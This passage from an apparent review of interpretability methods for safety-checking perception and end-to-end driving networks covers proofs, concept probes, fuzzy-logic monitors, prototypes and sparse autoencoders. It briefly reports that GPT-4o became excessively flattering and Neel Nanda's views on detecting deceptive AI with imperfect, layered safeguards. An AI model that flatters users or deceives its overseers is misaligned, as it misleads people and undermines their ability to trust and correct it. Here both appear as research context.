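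Its argument is strong against any short summary of everything a network does, but much weaker against a short statement of one property, which can be true even if its proof is long. Cheng and colleagues proved that a motorway-driving neural network never outputs a suggestion to move left faster than 3 metres per second when a vehicle is on that side. That statement fits on one line, although nobody could have summarised the whole network in one line.

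### How the parts work together

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook agree that isolated explanations fall short, but they conclude that researchers should study networks' internals more systematically. Popular tools give narrow explanations. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around a single input and shows which features mattered for that output. Kästner and Crook argue that engineers cannot use such explanations, however many they collect, to predict how the system will respond to something new. Exhaustive testing is also impossible because there are too many possible inputs.

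Kästner and Crook recommend the methods that biologists use on organisms. Researchers would divide an ability into smaller functions, find the parts that carry out each one, intervene on those parts to check, and work out how they produce the behaviour together. The account of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 is a small example. They admit that this takes much more time and labour than applying a ready-made tool.

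Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. A tool that highlighted the label as the decisive part of the picture would not explain why the label outweighs the object. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict how a label will affect the classification.

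An engineer could use such a finding to test a pedestrian detector. If the detector had neurons of this kind, lettering on a van or a jacket might affect it, and the test team could check this by photographing people in printed jackets.

But the example does not show that safety requires an account of the whole network. The researchers had no such account of CLIP, and predicted one type of mistake by understanding one family of neurons. CLIP could still fail for many reasons unrelated to writing. The case is good evidence that partial explanations can establish existence claims, but it does not support the idea that a better account of a network's organisation would establish a universal one.

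### What partial understanding is worth

An engineer who wants to know whether a detector relies on kerbs does not need to know how it recognises lorries. Some sceptics argue that a network that does not reduce to simple principles will never be fully explained, and that if a network does reduce to them, engineers would do better to build a readable system from those principles than to extract them from a trained network. This dilemma affects only people who want to understand everything in the network. Recognising a mechanism in a finished network may also be easier than designing one that works.

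Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for complete understanding but has largely given up on it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he argued that nobody should expect certainty from interpretability or any other field of safety. He would settle for methods that detect deceptive AI systems with medium reliability, and would try to make them as strong as possible. In his introduction, Wiblin suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still help a great deal, provided other safeguards fill the gaps. At those rates, an auditor would miss about a fifth of the model's concepts.

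Wiblin raised the worry that deception could lie in the 10 per cent, or the 1 per cent, that nobody understands. A pedestrian detector's rare failures could also come from the unexplained part, even though the detector has no intention to hide anything. Nanda's answer is to layer several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes. An added safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches defects the others miss. Suppose road tests miss 10 per cent of a detector's serious defects. If looking inside the network reveals half of those, 5 per cent remain undetected, but if it reveals only defects that the tests had already found, 10 per cent still do.

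Nanda also gave an example of how a convincing explanation can mislead people who try to repair a model. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact rather than replacing it. After a sentence mentioning the Eiffel Tower, the edited model answered "Rome" when asked where Barack Obama was born. An engineer who "corrected" a detector's kerb neuron could similarly hide the fault in the test frames and create a new one elsewhere.

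### From explanations to proofs

The strongest evidence against the composition premise as a principle comes from very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only one layer each, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences.

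The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a sequence. Each network gives every number a weight, called attention, and copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In a difficult sequence such as 62, 61, 61, 61, the largest number therefore receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent, of the attention, more than the other three together.

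They then turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The calculation assumes that anything the explanation does not cover lowers accuracy as much as possible. This provides the limit on $r(i)$ that a list of explanations lacks.

| What the proof relies on | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences that could be wrong |
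|---|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 5 million |

The proof in the middle row has far fewer cases to check because a network of this design must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use what the researchers learned about attention, but they guarantee much less because the explanation fits the network only approximately. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

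Like the motorway proof, this is a counterexample to Worden's claim that nobody can deduce general properties of a network from its weights. It also shows where the composition premise is strong. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained remainders in different parts of the network ruined some of the proofs. They did not know how these remainders combined, so they had to assume the worst case at every step, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

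*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error that the explanation adds at that layer. Suppose every layer adds 0.01. If no layer magnifies differences, the limit after ten layers is 0.1. If each layer can double them, it is 10.23. In the real network most of these errors may cancel out, but a proof cannot assume so without a reason.

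The same paper also tries to remove the need for people to write each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for only 30 per cent of the total on average, and interactions among features produced large error terms. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions raised the share to 80 per cent, but also increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The resulting limits were informative for a single layer, but still not for the whole model.

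Other extensions have also been limited to small or artificial tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned several rival explanations of the same networks into proofs. Its new explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs, and the paper concludes that the earlier ones had not fully explained the networks. A proof can therefore measure how complete an explanation is, which a list of well-chosen examples cannot do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a kind of layer Gross and colleagues had left out, in which neurons apply functions such as $\max(0, \cdot)$.

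Hadad and colleagues searched image networks for circuits, small sets of filters that reproduce the network's output when everything else is switched off. One network recognised traffic signs, which makes this the work closest to driving. When they checked candidate circuits only on sample images, 27.6 per cent of the resulting circuits stayed close to the network's output under every small change to those images. When a verification program checked every step of the search, all of the resulting circuits did. These circuits were hardly larger, with 29.6 filters on average instead of 28.9, but each took about 16 minutes to find instead of a tenth of a second.

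Such a certificate guarantees that the circuit agrees with the network near the chosen images, but not that either is right. If the network misreads a sign, a faithful circuit misreads it too. Hadad and colleagues add that verification programs cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights. Its method estimates the average output by calculating how the weights transform the distribution of inputs, which takes less computation than running the network on random samples. The paper conjectures that similar methods could match any sampling procedure for trained networks, given information about the training. It calls this conjecture bold because its truth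 would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Even if the conjecture is true, an accurate average would not reveal a rare failure.

All the proofs of accuracy also need a rule that defines the right answer. Gross and colleagues had a complete rule, "output the largest number", and knew every possible input and how often it occurred. A pedestrian detector has no such rule, and nobody knows all its possible inputs or their frequencies. Even a complete explanation of its neurons would therefore leave no precise statement of accuracy to prove, so the specification premise is a bigger obstacle to this kind of proof than the composition premise.

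### Which conclusion follows

Explaining single neurons can help in judging whether a network is safe. The neurons in CLIP that respond to written words account for a real defect, and knowing about them makes it possible to predict which pictures will trigger it. CLIP does not drive a car, but the argument for the strongest reading, that explaining neurons gives no help at all, would apply to CLIP too, so this example shows that the reading is false.

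The weaker claim, that neuron explanations alone cannot support a safety case, is correct for perception networks of the size used in vehicles, because nobody can yet put a useful bound on what the unexplained parts might do. This is a limitation of current methods, and it does not hold for all networks, as the small transformers show.

It is harder to decide whether the explanations are worth the effort. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) defends the field and gives several examples of interpretability work that led to better models, but says he cannot yet point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the cause by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. If his own livelihood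 depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model fail, and he would invest in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough.

The useful comparison for a car manufacturer would be between two teams with the same budget and the same detector, one collecting difficult frames and the other examining neurons to decide which frames to collect. The cost objection would be convincing if the second team found no serious defects that the first missed.

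## Using human concepts as the unit of assessment

Explanations of single neurons are a poor match for the requirement "wherever a head is visible, the detector must report a person", because it is about heads and people. Gesina Schwalbe developed a way to check such requirements during her doctorate at the University of Bamberg, while working for the car supplier Continental. She looks inside the network for things people can name, and accepts that a head may correspond to a weighted combination of many neurons. Her approach therefore allows for much of the holism premise but conflicts with the composition premise.

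### Locating heads in a layer

To find heads in a trained detector, an engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect images and mark where heads appear in them.
2. Run the images through the detector, without changing its weights, and record the activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$ of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from those activations whether a head is present: $h = \sigma(w_1a_1 + \dots + w_ma_m + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.
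4. Test the classifier on images it has not seen, repeat the procedure for other layers, and keep the layer that works best.

The weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the concept's direction. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) describes this direction as perpendicular to the boundary between activations with the concept and those without it. Applying the classifier at every position in the layer produces a map of where the heads are.

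Unlike a search for single neurons, this procedure does not depend on how a concept is divided among neurons. The random mixing that removed most of Bau and colleagues' matches would not have hindered the procedure, because a linear classifier could have learned new weights to undo it.

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid located body parts in two object detectors trained on everyday photographs. They measured success by intersection over union, the overlap ratio that Bau and colleagues used. In the larger detector, Mask R-CNN, the ratio was 0.44 for eyes, 0.33 for arms and legs, and 0.18 for wrists. If a real wrist and the predicted one each cover 100 pixels, a ratio of 0.18 means they share only about 31 pixels. The smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, had lower ratios for all five body parts tested. Any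 requirement checked with these classifiers therefore relies on rather inaccurate readings.

A low ratio does not prove that the network lacks the concept, because the search may have failed. Schwalbe and Schels looked for the digit 3 in a small network that recognised traffic signs with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Their best training method reached an average ratio of 0.473 when they first trained the classifier on a simpler task, but only 0.094 when they did not. They also had to give the classifier a large enough area to work with, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

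### Checking how a detector encodes a street

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, turned this search into requirements for a pedestrian detector. The network must encode the concepts that matter for the task, such as eyes, because when someone is about to step out from behind a parked car, only their face may be visible above it. It must encode related concepts in related ways. It should not depend on anything irrelevant to the task, and the rules it applies to the concepts should make sense.

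To check relations, Schwalbe compared directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + \dots + u_mv_m}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the networks she studied, the direction for "arm" was most similar to the one for "hand", and the direction for "leg" to the one for "foot". These four directions were more similar to one another than to the direction for "eye". An engineer would hope for this result, but an arm and a hand are also next to each other in almost every image, so the similarity may partly reflect that rather than anything the network represents about limbs.

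The check for irrelevant influences could also show whether a network treats a street light as evidence of a person. Pedestrians often wait near street lights, so a network could learn this association and then miss people at unlit crossings. Schwalbe tested for a different bias, whether networks encode the body parts of near and distant people differently. She trained a separate classifier on people at each of three distances and compared the classifiers' directions. The directions for near and distant people differed most but were still very similar. Classifiers trained on all distances also located body parts about equally well at each distance. These results make a strong dependence on distance less likely, at least for the body parts and networks she tested.

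Schwalbe and colleagues also worked on replacing the last part of a network with readable rules that take concepts as inputs and imitate the network's answers. Someone inspecting the rules might notice, for example, that they require legs and a head but ignore their positions, so two people could end up in a single box.

### From an internal part to a module

Schwalbe and Schels proposed two ways of using concepts during development. In *concept enforcement*, engineers choose the concepts and relations that matter for the task and use them to write formal rules, such as "pedestrians usually don't fly". A verification program then searches for violations, and the engineers either retrain the network on them or change the training objective to penalise them.

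The other proposal is to split the network. Engineers would identify the concepts it already contains, delete its weak connections, and cut it where the intermediate outputs are readable. They would then retrain the pieces if necessary and assess each one separately. For example, one piece might turn an image into a map of body parts, and the next might use that map to detect pedestrians.

This would remove the difference between neurons and modules that the composition premise relies on. A body-part map with a stated meaning is an interface, and engineers can set a requirement for each side of it. But if only the named concepts pass through the interface, the second piece loses everything else that the original network used. If unnamed activations also pass through, the requirement for the interface no longer covers everything that crosses it. Schwalbe and Schels's only experiment was the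 search for digits in traffic signs, so they tested neither proposal on a pedestrian detector.

### A head implies a person

Schwalbe and colleagues did test rules on existing detectors. Take the rule "a head implies a person", which is a partial specification of the detector's behaviour. Let $h$ be the classifier's value for a head and $p$ the detector's value for a person in the same place. Ordinary logic needs a yes or a no for each, so engineers have to choose a cut-off, such as 0.5. Fuzzy logic works with the values themselves and gives the rule a truth value between 0 and 1. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth value is

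$$\min(1,\; 1 - h + p)$$

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements.

| Logic | Truth value | $h = 0.9$, $p = 0.3$ | $h = 0.55$, $p = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cut-off 0.5 | 0 if $h \ge 0.5$ and $p < 0.5$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1, 1 - h + p)$ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Product | $1 - h + hp$ | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gödel | $\max(1 - h, p)$ | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With the cut-off, both cases count as equally serious violations. Łukasiewicz logic distinguishes a clear head without a person from two values that are both close to the middle, because its truth value falls below 1 by exactly the amount by which $h$ exceeds $p$. If the values were accurate probabilities, $h$ would never exceed $p$, because a head implies a person. The truth value itself is not a probability, so the detector may well have missed a pedestrian in the second case even though the rule scores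 0.9.

In their main experiments, Schwalbe and colleagues compared ordinary, Łukasiewicz and product logic. Their rule was that an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle implies a person, and they calculated its truth value for every pixel. An image triggered an alarm if the rule's average truth value was low enough in any window of 33 by 33 pixels. They counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed a person across at least half of such a window.

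Graded values helped mainly when the alarm threshold was not adjusted. The researchers scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faulty images found and is 1 for a perfect monitor. With the threshold at 0.5, F1 for EfficientDet was 0.41 with ordinary logic and 0.59 with Łukasiewicz logic. With the best threshold for each logic, F1 was about 0.75 for both.

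Schwalbe and colleagues report that the monitor could find at least 98 per cent of EfficientDet's faulty images while at least 60 per cent of its alarms were right. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many images were faulty, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would find every faulty image. The chance that a faulty image gets a higher alarm score than a sound one is more informative. It was about 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 0.5. The monitor was therefore better than chance but a poor safeguard on its own, and it was less useful for Mask R-CNN, the better detector.

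It did help people find kinds of failure. In the images that broke the rule most badly, the researchers found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an obstacle hid the middle of their body, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Engineers can use each of these findings to decide which training images to add. The photographs were not from car cameras, and the study did not compare this search with a simpler one, such as looking at the detections with the lowest confidence.

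The rule also misses cases where neither the classifier nor the detector responds to a person, because $h$ and $p$ are then both close to 0 and the truth value is close to 1. Both use activations from the same network, so they may well fail together on a dark street, with one missing the person and the other missing the head. An independent sensor would be more likely to catch that failure.

### Readable but unused

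A network may contain a concept that has no effect on its answer. In the earlier example with two neurons, the direction $0.8\,n_1 - 0.6\,n_2$ identified poles perfectly, but the score for a person, $0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$, did not depend on it. Moving the activations a small step along the pole direction changes the score by $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$ times the step's length. Schwalbe and Schels mention using this kind of calculation to measure how much a concept contributes to a decision. A complete check requires repeating the calculation on many images, because in a real network the result can differ between images.

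Rules have the same problem. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, a paper from Schwalbe's later group at the University of Lübeck, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that a red octagon implies a stop sign. If the classifier for octagons never responds, this rule is always true, even if the network recognises stop signs in some other way. Dankworth and colleagues therefore warn that high compliance with rules does not show that the network uses them, and they did not adopt compliance as their main measure.

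They instead searched for failures with an attack designed to break a rule, rather than to produce a wrong answer as standard attacks do. For example, the attack could make "stop sign" disappear while leaving "red" and "octagon" in place. They used Gödel logic for this, in which the truth value of "red and octagon" is the smaller of the truth values of "red" and "octagon".

To test whether retraining on such images removes bad habits, the researchers pasted a small coloured rectangle into photographs of traffic signs, with a different one for each kind of sign, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. One network, a vision transformer, had an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original data. Retraining raised this to 0.926 with images from a standard attack and to 0.939 with images that broke rules. For a small network called ResNet-8, the score rose from 0.296 to 0.861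 and 0.881 respectively, but the difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from adversarial retraining of either kind. The standard method also usually protected better against standard attacks. On unaltered traffic signs, for instance, the vision transformer scored 0.866 under attack after standard retraining and 0.689 after retraining with rules.

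A broken rule can also be a false alarm. In an earlier position paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) point out that concept classifiers are noisy, so misleading them is probably easier than disrupting the network's logic. An attack on the rule about stop signs might succeed by making the classifier detect an octagon that is not there. Engineers then have to find out whether the network or the classifier failed.

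### Changing a representation

Representation engineering can change a concept inside a network as well as read it. The AI Frontiers commentary by Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop the approach, and Laura Hiscott presents it as the alternative to studying neurons. Most of the work concerns language models. Researchers give a model pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as instructions to answer honestly and dishonestly, and record the activations for both. The average difference between the activations, or the main direction along which they differ, represents that quality. Researchers can then measure how strongly the direction is present in a new case, or add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

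An engineer could do the same with a pedestrian detector by recording the same street with and without a person in it. If adding the "head" direction to the activations for an empty pavement raised the pedestrian score, the later layers would evidently respond to that direction. This tests whether the network uses the direction more directly than a classifier's accuracy does. However, a large enough addition can produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary driving.

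The choice of pairs matters as well. In the two-neuron example, a person produced the activations (0.6, 0.8) and a pole (0.8, −0.6). An engineer who compared people with poles would obtain the difference (−0.2, 1.4). The readout $-0.2\,n_1 + 1.4\,n_2$ separates the two, giving 1 for a person and −1 for a pole, but it gives 0 for a person standing next to a pole, with activations of (1.4, 0.2). The direction represents "person instead of pole", so a safety monitor based on it could miss a person standing next to a pole.

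Representation engineering closely resembles Schwalbe's approach, which also represents a concept by a direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of explaining neurons one by one therefore does not apply to assessing a detector by its concepts. But neither approach explains how the earlier layers produce a direction, so an engineer may establish that a detector responds to heads without learning when it will fail to detect one.

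### Detectors built around readable units

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, developers can design one that has to use them. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, did this with an existing pedestrian detector called CSP. An ordinary network first converts each region of the image into 256 numbers. The detector then measures the distance $d$ between those numbers and each of four *prototypes*, which are reference points that training places close to the values typical of the centre of a pedestrian. It converts each distance into a similarity:

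$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + 0.0001}$$

With natural logarithms, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a distance of 5 gives about 0.18. The detector rescales the four similarities, adds them with learned weights to get a confidence score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is high enough. An engineer can therefore see exactly how much each prototype contributed to a detection. The detector calculates the score only from these similarities, so they cannot be readable but unused.

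Built-in structure did not reduce the detectors' accuracy in this study. The researchers tested them on street scenes from the CityPersons dataset, counting only pedestrians who were more than 50 pixels tall and at most 35 per cent hidden. They measured accuracy by the miss rate, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms.

| Detector | Miss rate | Miss rate, heavily hidden pedestrians |
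|---|---|---|
| Simplified CSP, no prototypes | 14.90% | 53.85% |
| One prototype | 14.72% | 52.31% |
| Four prototypes | 13.78% | 49.18% |
| Full CSP, no prototypes | 11.00% | 49.30% |

(The text of the paper gives 15.52 per cent for the simplified version, which would make the comparison slightly more favourable to prototypes.) The simplified version is the fair comparison because it and the detectors with prototypes lack the same refinements. However, neither was the best detector available, and the paper does not show whether prototypes would still help with the refinements added.

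Feifel and colleagues argue that the safety benefit lies in traceability. Like ISO 26262, the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace detailed requirements to code. Feifel's team wrote six such requirements and linked them to source code and to particular learned parameters, such as the prototypes. This goes further than the neuron tracing that Cheng and colleagues proposed, because the developers decide in advance what each set of parameters is for.

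The requirements are weak, though, because a detector could meet all six and still miss most pedestrians. One is that the space of activations "shall be explicitly structured", and another is that confidence scores must come from an interpretable process. The prototypes also have no names. Training determines what they represent, and the network that calculates the 256 numbers still cannot be interpreted. The paper's evidence that the requirements were met is a set of plots in which correct detections lie near the prototypes and the background lies further away. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing safety argument would also need measurable tests derived from the requirements.

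Patrick Feifel continued this work in his dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, which he defended in December 2025. He replaces the unnamed prototypes with body parts. Training pulls the activations for each body part together and pushes those for different parts apart, and the detector recognises a part by its similarity to the corresponding direction. Feifel trained the detector on labelled artificial images and unlabelled real ones. He reports that it adapted successfully to real streets and that the added structure improved its performance on new data. He also proposes measures of how much interpretability contributes to safety, which the 2021 paper lacked.

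Feifel concludes that building interpretability into a detector makes a safety argument possible. His design gives engineers something to write requirements about, such as how reliably the detector finds legs when a parked car hides the rest of the body. But engineers would still have to test whether the direction for "leg" responds to legs in every street and whether it also responds to bollards, just as they would have to test the detector as a whole.

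### Concepts missing from the list

Methods that start from named concepts can check only the concepts someone has named. The five body parts that Schwalbe and colleagues used do not include the torso, so their rule may not react when the network misses a person in a long coat seen from behind. They also warn that rules about anatomy can carry human bias and lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule that every person has visible legs would work worst for some wheelchair users.

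The same gap affects what engineers can conclude about the whole network. Like a list of explained neurons, a list of concepts sets no limit on $r(i)$, the contribution of everything it omits. In a detector that can use only the listed concepts, $r(i)$ is zero by design, but the detector cannot recognise someone by a feature that is not on the list. Dictionaries learned without labels do not need such a list, but somebody has to work out what each entry means.

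## Learned features inside end-to-end driving models

Engineers can check Schwalbe's rule that a head implies a person only if the network's output identifies people. An end-to-end driving model instead outputs a driving path, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds. It is a single network that computes this path from sensor data, without separately specified modules for perception and planning.

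### What disappears with the list of boxes

If the camera network in a modular vehicle misses a person on the pavement and the car drives past safely, a test engineer can still find the miss by comparing the network's bounding boxes with the labelled frame. An end-to-end model that misses the same person may produce the same path as one that detected them, in which case checking the path won't expose the miss until somebody steps into the road.

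Evidence about the path therefore takes much longer to collect than evidence about a detector. If a car passes 1,000 people a day and has to change its path for one of them, engineers can score a detector on all 1,000 but the path on only one. The earlier bound of about one miss in a thousand required 3,000 independent cases. At these invented rates, one car could supply that many for a detector in three days, but would need more than eight years for the path.

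Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that end-to-end models no longer have the interfaces that made module tests possible. They add that developers therefore look for the causes of failures by collecting more data and retraining, guided mainly by guesswork.

This also strengthens the composition premise, because a module differed from a neuron in having its own interface and requirement. In an end-to-end model, no part between the camera and the path has to have either, so the argument against explaining neurons extends to everything inside the vehicle's main software.

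Some developers keep a partial boundary between perception and planning by training the model to produce extra outputs, such as a map of occupied space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) objects that these outputs give clues about what the model has recognised but do not identify what the planner uses. A model could mark a pedestrian on the map and still choose a path without taking them into account.

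### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on recorded activations from one layer of the driving model, whose own weights stay fixed. For a layer with activations $x$, it calculates

$$z = \max(0,\; \text{TopK}(Wx)), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_nd_n$$

The encoder $W$ gives each of the $n$ entries in a dictionary a value. The top-k step keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the maximum sets any negative ones to zero. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction $d_j$ by its value $z_j$ and sums the results to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations $x$. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise the reconstruction loss, $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, over many frames. Because only $k$ entries can be active at once, researchers hope that each entry, called a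 feature, will represent one thing that appears in some scenes and not in others.

In the earlier layer of two neurons, a person produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), a pole (0.8, −0.6) and a litter bin (1, 0). If the autoencoder has learned these three directions and its encoder measures how far the activations point along each, a bin alone gives 0.6 for the person, 0.8 for the pole and 1 for the bin. With $k = 1$, the top-k step keeps only the 1, which removes the false reading of 0.6 for a person.

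For a person next to a pole, the activations are (1.4, 0.2) and the values are 1, 1 and 1.4. The autoencoder keeps only the 1.4 and reports a litter bin. Its reconstruction of the activations, (1.4, 0), has a squared error of 0.04, only 2 per cent of the squared length of the original, but a monitor that relied on the features would miss the pedestrian.

Researchers name a feature, like a neuron, by looking at the frames that activate it most, so they risk being misled by the kind of patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. They suppress a feature by setting its $z_j$ to zero, or amplify it by increasing $z_j$, then decode and run the rest of the driving model on the altered copy. Either change shifts the activations of the whole layer along one direction.

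### Three features switched off

Motzkus works at the German company AUMOVIO and the University of Bamberg. He and Bernhard studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPAD, which predict how well each of many candidate paths would score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. iPAD mainly scores the overall result, while GTRS has a separate output for each criterion, including collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The autoencoder is placed just before these outputs, so every candidate path has its own set of active features.

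Replacing activations in GTRS with an autoencoder's copy can noticeably change its driving score, even when no feature is suppressed. Its overall score was 0.524 without an autoencoder. With a dictionary of 128 features, the copy captured 98.1 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the score fell to 0.418. A dictionary of 1,024 features with 128 active at once captured 99.2 per cent, and the score rose to 0.552. Motzkus and Bernhard chose a dictionary of 256 features, which captured 99.5 per cent and scored 0.497, because its features corresponded best to the car's speed, acceleration and route command. The lower scores suggest that a copy can capture nearly all the variance and still lose something the model needs.

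Several features responded to a car ahead, varying with its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. When the model chose to go straight, that feature was highly active but counted against the chosen path, as an engineer would expect. Motzkus and Bernhard do not think naming every feature is generally feasible.

To link features to scores, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each feature's influence from gradients, which show how a score responds to a tiny change in the feature. They then replaced the most promising features, one at a time, with their average values and measured how much each score changed. The features for a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a light. An engineer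 could use this finding to choose test scenes, such as a red light with no other car in sight, though the paper does not report such a test.

The team also found that removing the rear camera's picture left iPAD's features unchanged, and that its predictions did not depend on that camera. This is useful to know because a car may have to change lanes, but blanking out the picture and comparing the paths would have shown it without an autoencoder.

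The main intervention suppressed features 177, 59 and 71 of GTRS on the NAVSIM evaluation data. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| Score | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
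| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall gain is 0.096 over the model with the autoencoder and 0.069 over the original model. The score for traffic lights barely changed, but it was already nearly perfect. Progress fell by 0.1, and Motzkus and Bernhard say the altered model drives more conservatively. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from choosing slower paths, which a developer could also achieve by giving progress less weight.

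The paper does not explain what any of the three features represents. The researchers selected them for their influence on the scores, so the experiment shows that switching off certain features can improve a model, but not that understanding those features contributed to the improvement. The most important missing comparison is a test that suppresses three ordinary neurons chosen in the same way. Without that test, or one with three random features, it is unclear how much the autoencoder contributed.

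### Features that follow the route instruction

Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University built a smaller model that takes in images from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight). The model combines these inputs into 384 numbers, generates 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Their autoencoder also has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once. It may find clearer directions than the neurons provide, but it is poorly suited to undoing superposition because it has no more features than the layer has neurons.

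The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups. They labelled each group with its most common route instruction and assigned every scene to its most active group. The group labels predicted the scenes' route instructions with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the model's inputs, and a layer that merely copied it would allow perfect recovery. Most scenes also involved driving straight ahead. The accuracies were 99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right, which imply that between about 78 and 89 per cent of scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. Two of the groups also separated slow from fast driving, but the model receives the car's past speed too.

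Gagvani and colleagues recognised the problem and measured how much the features depend on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three route instructions and with the car's past motion set to either stationary or about 6 metres per second. They divided the variance of the features among the inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction, the past motion and their interaction.

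These shares depend on the chosen contrasts, since a stationary car and a moving one need very different plans. A low share for the image is not in itself a defect, but it means that a feature may be most active in frames with the same speed and route. An engineer who looked only at the pictures could wrongly conclude that the feature responds to something visible.

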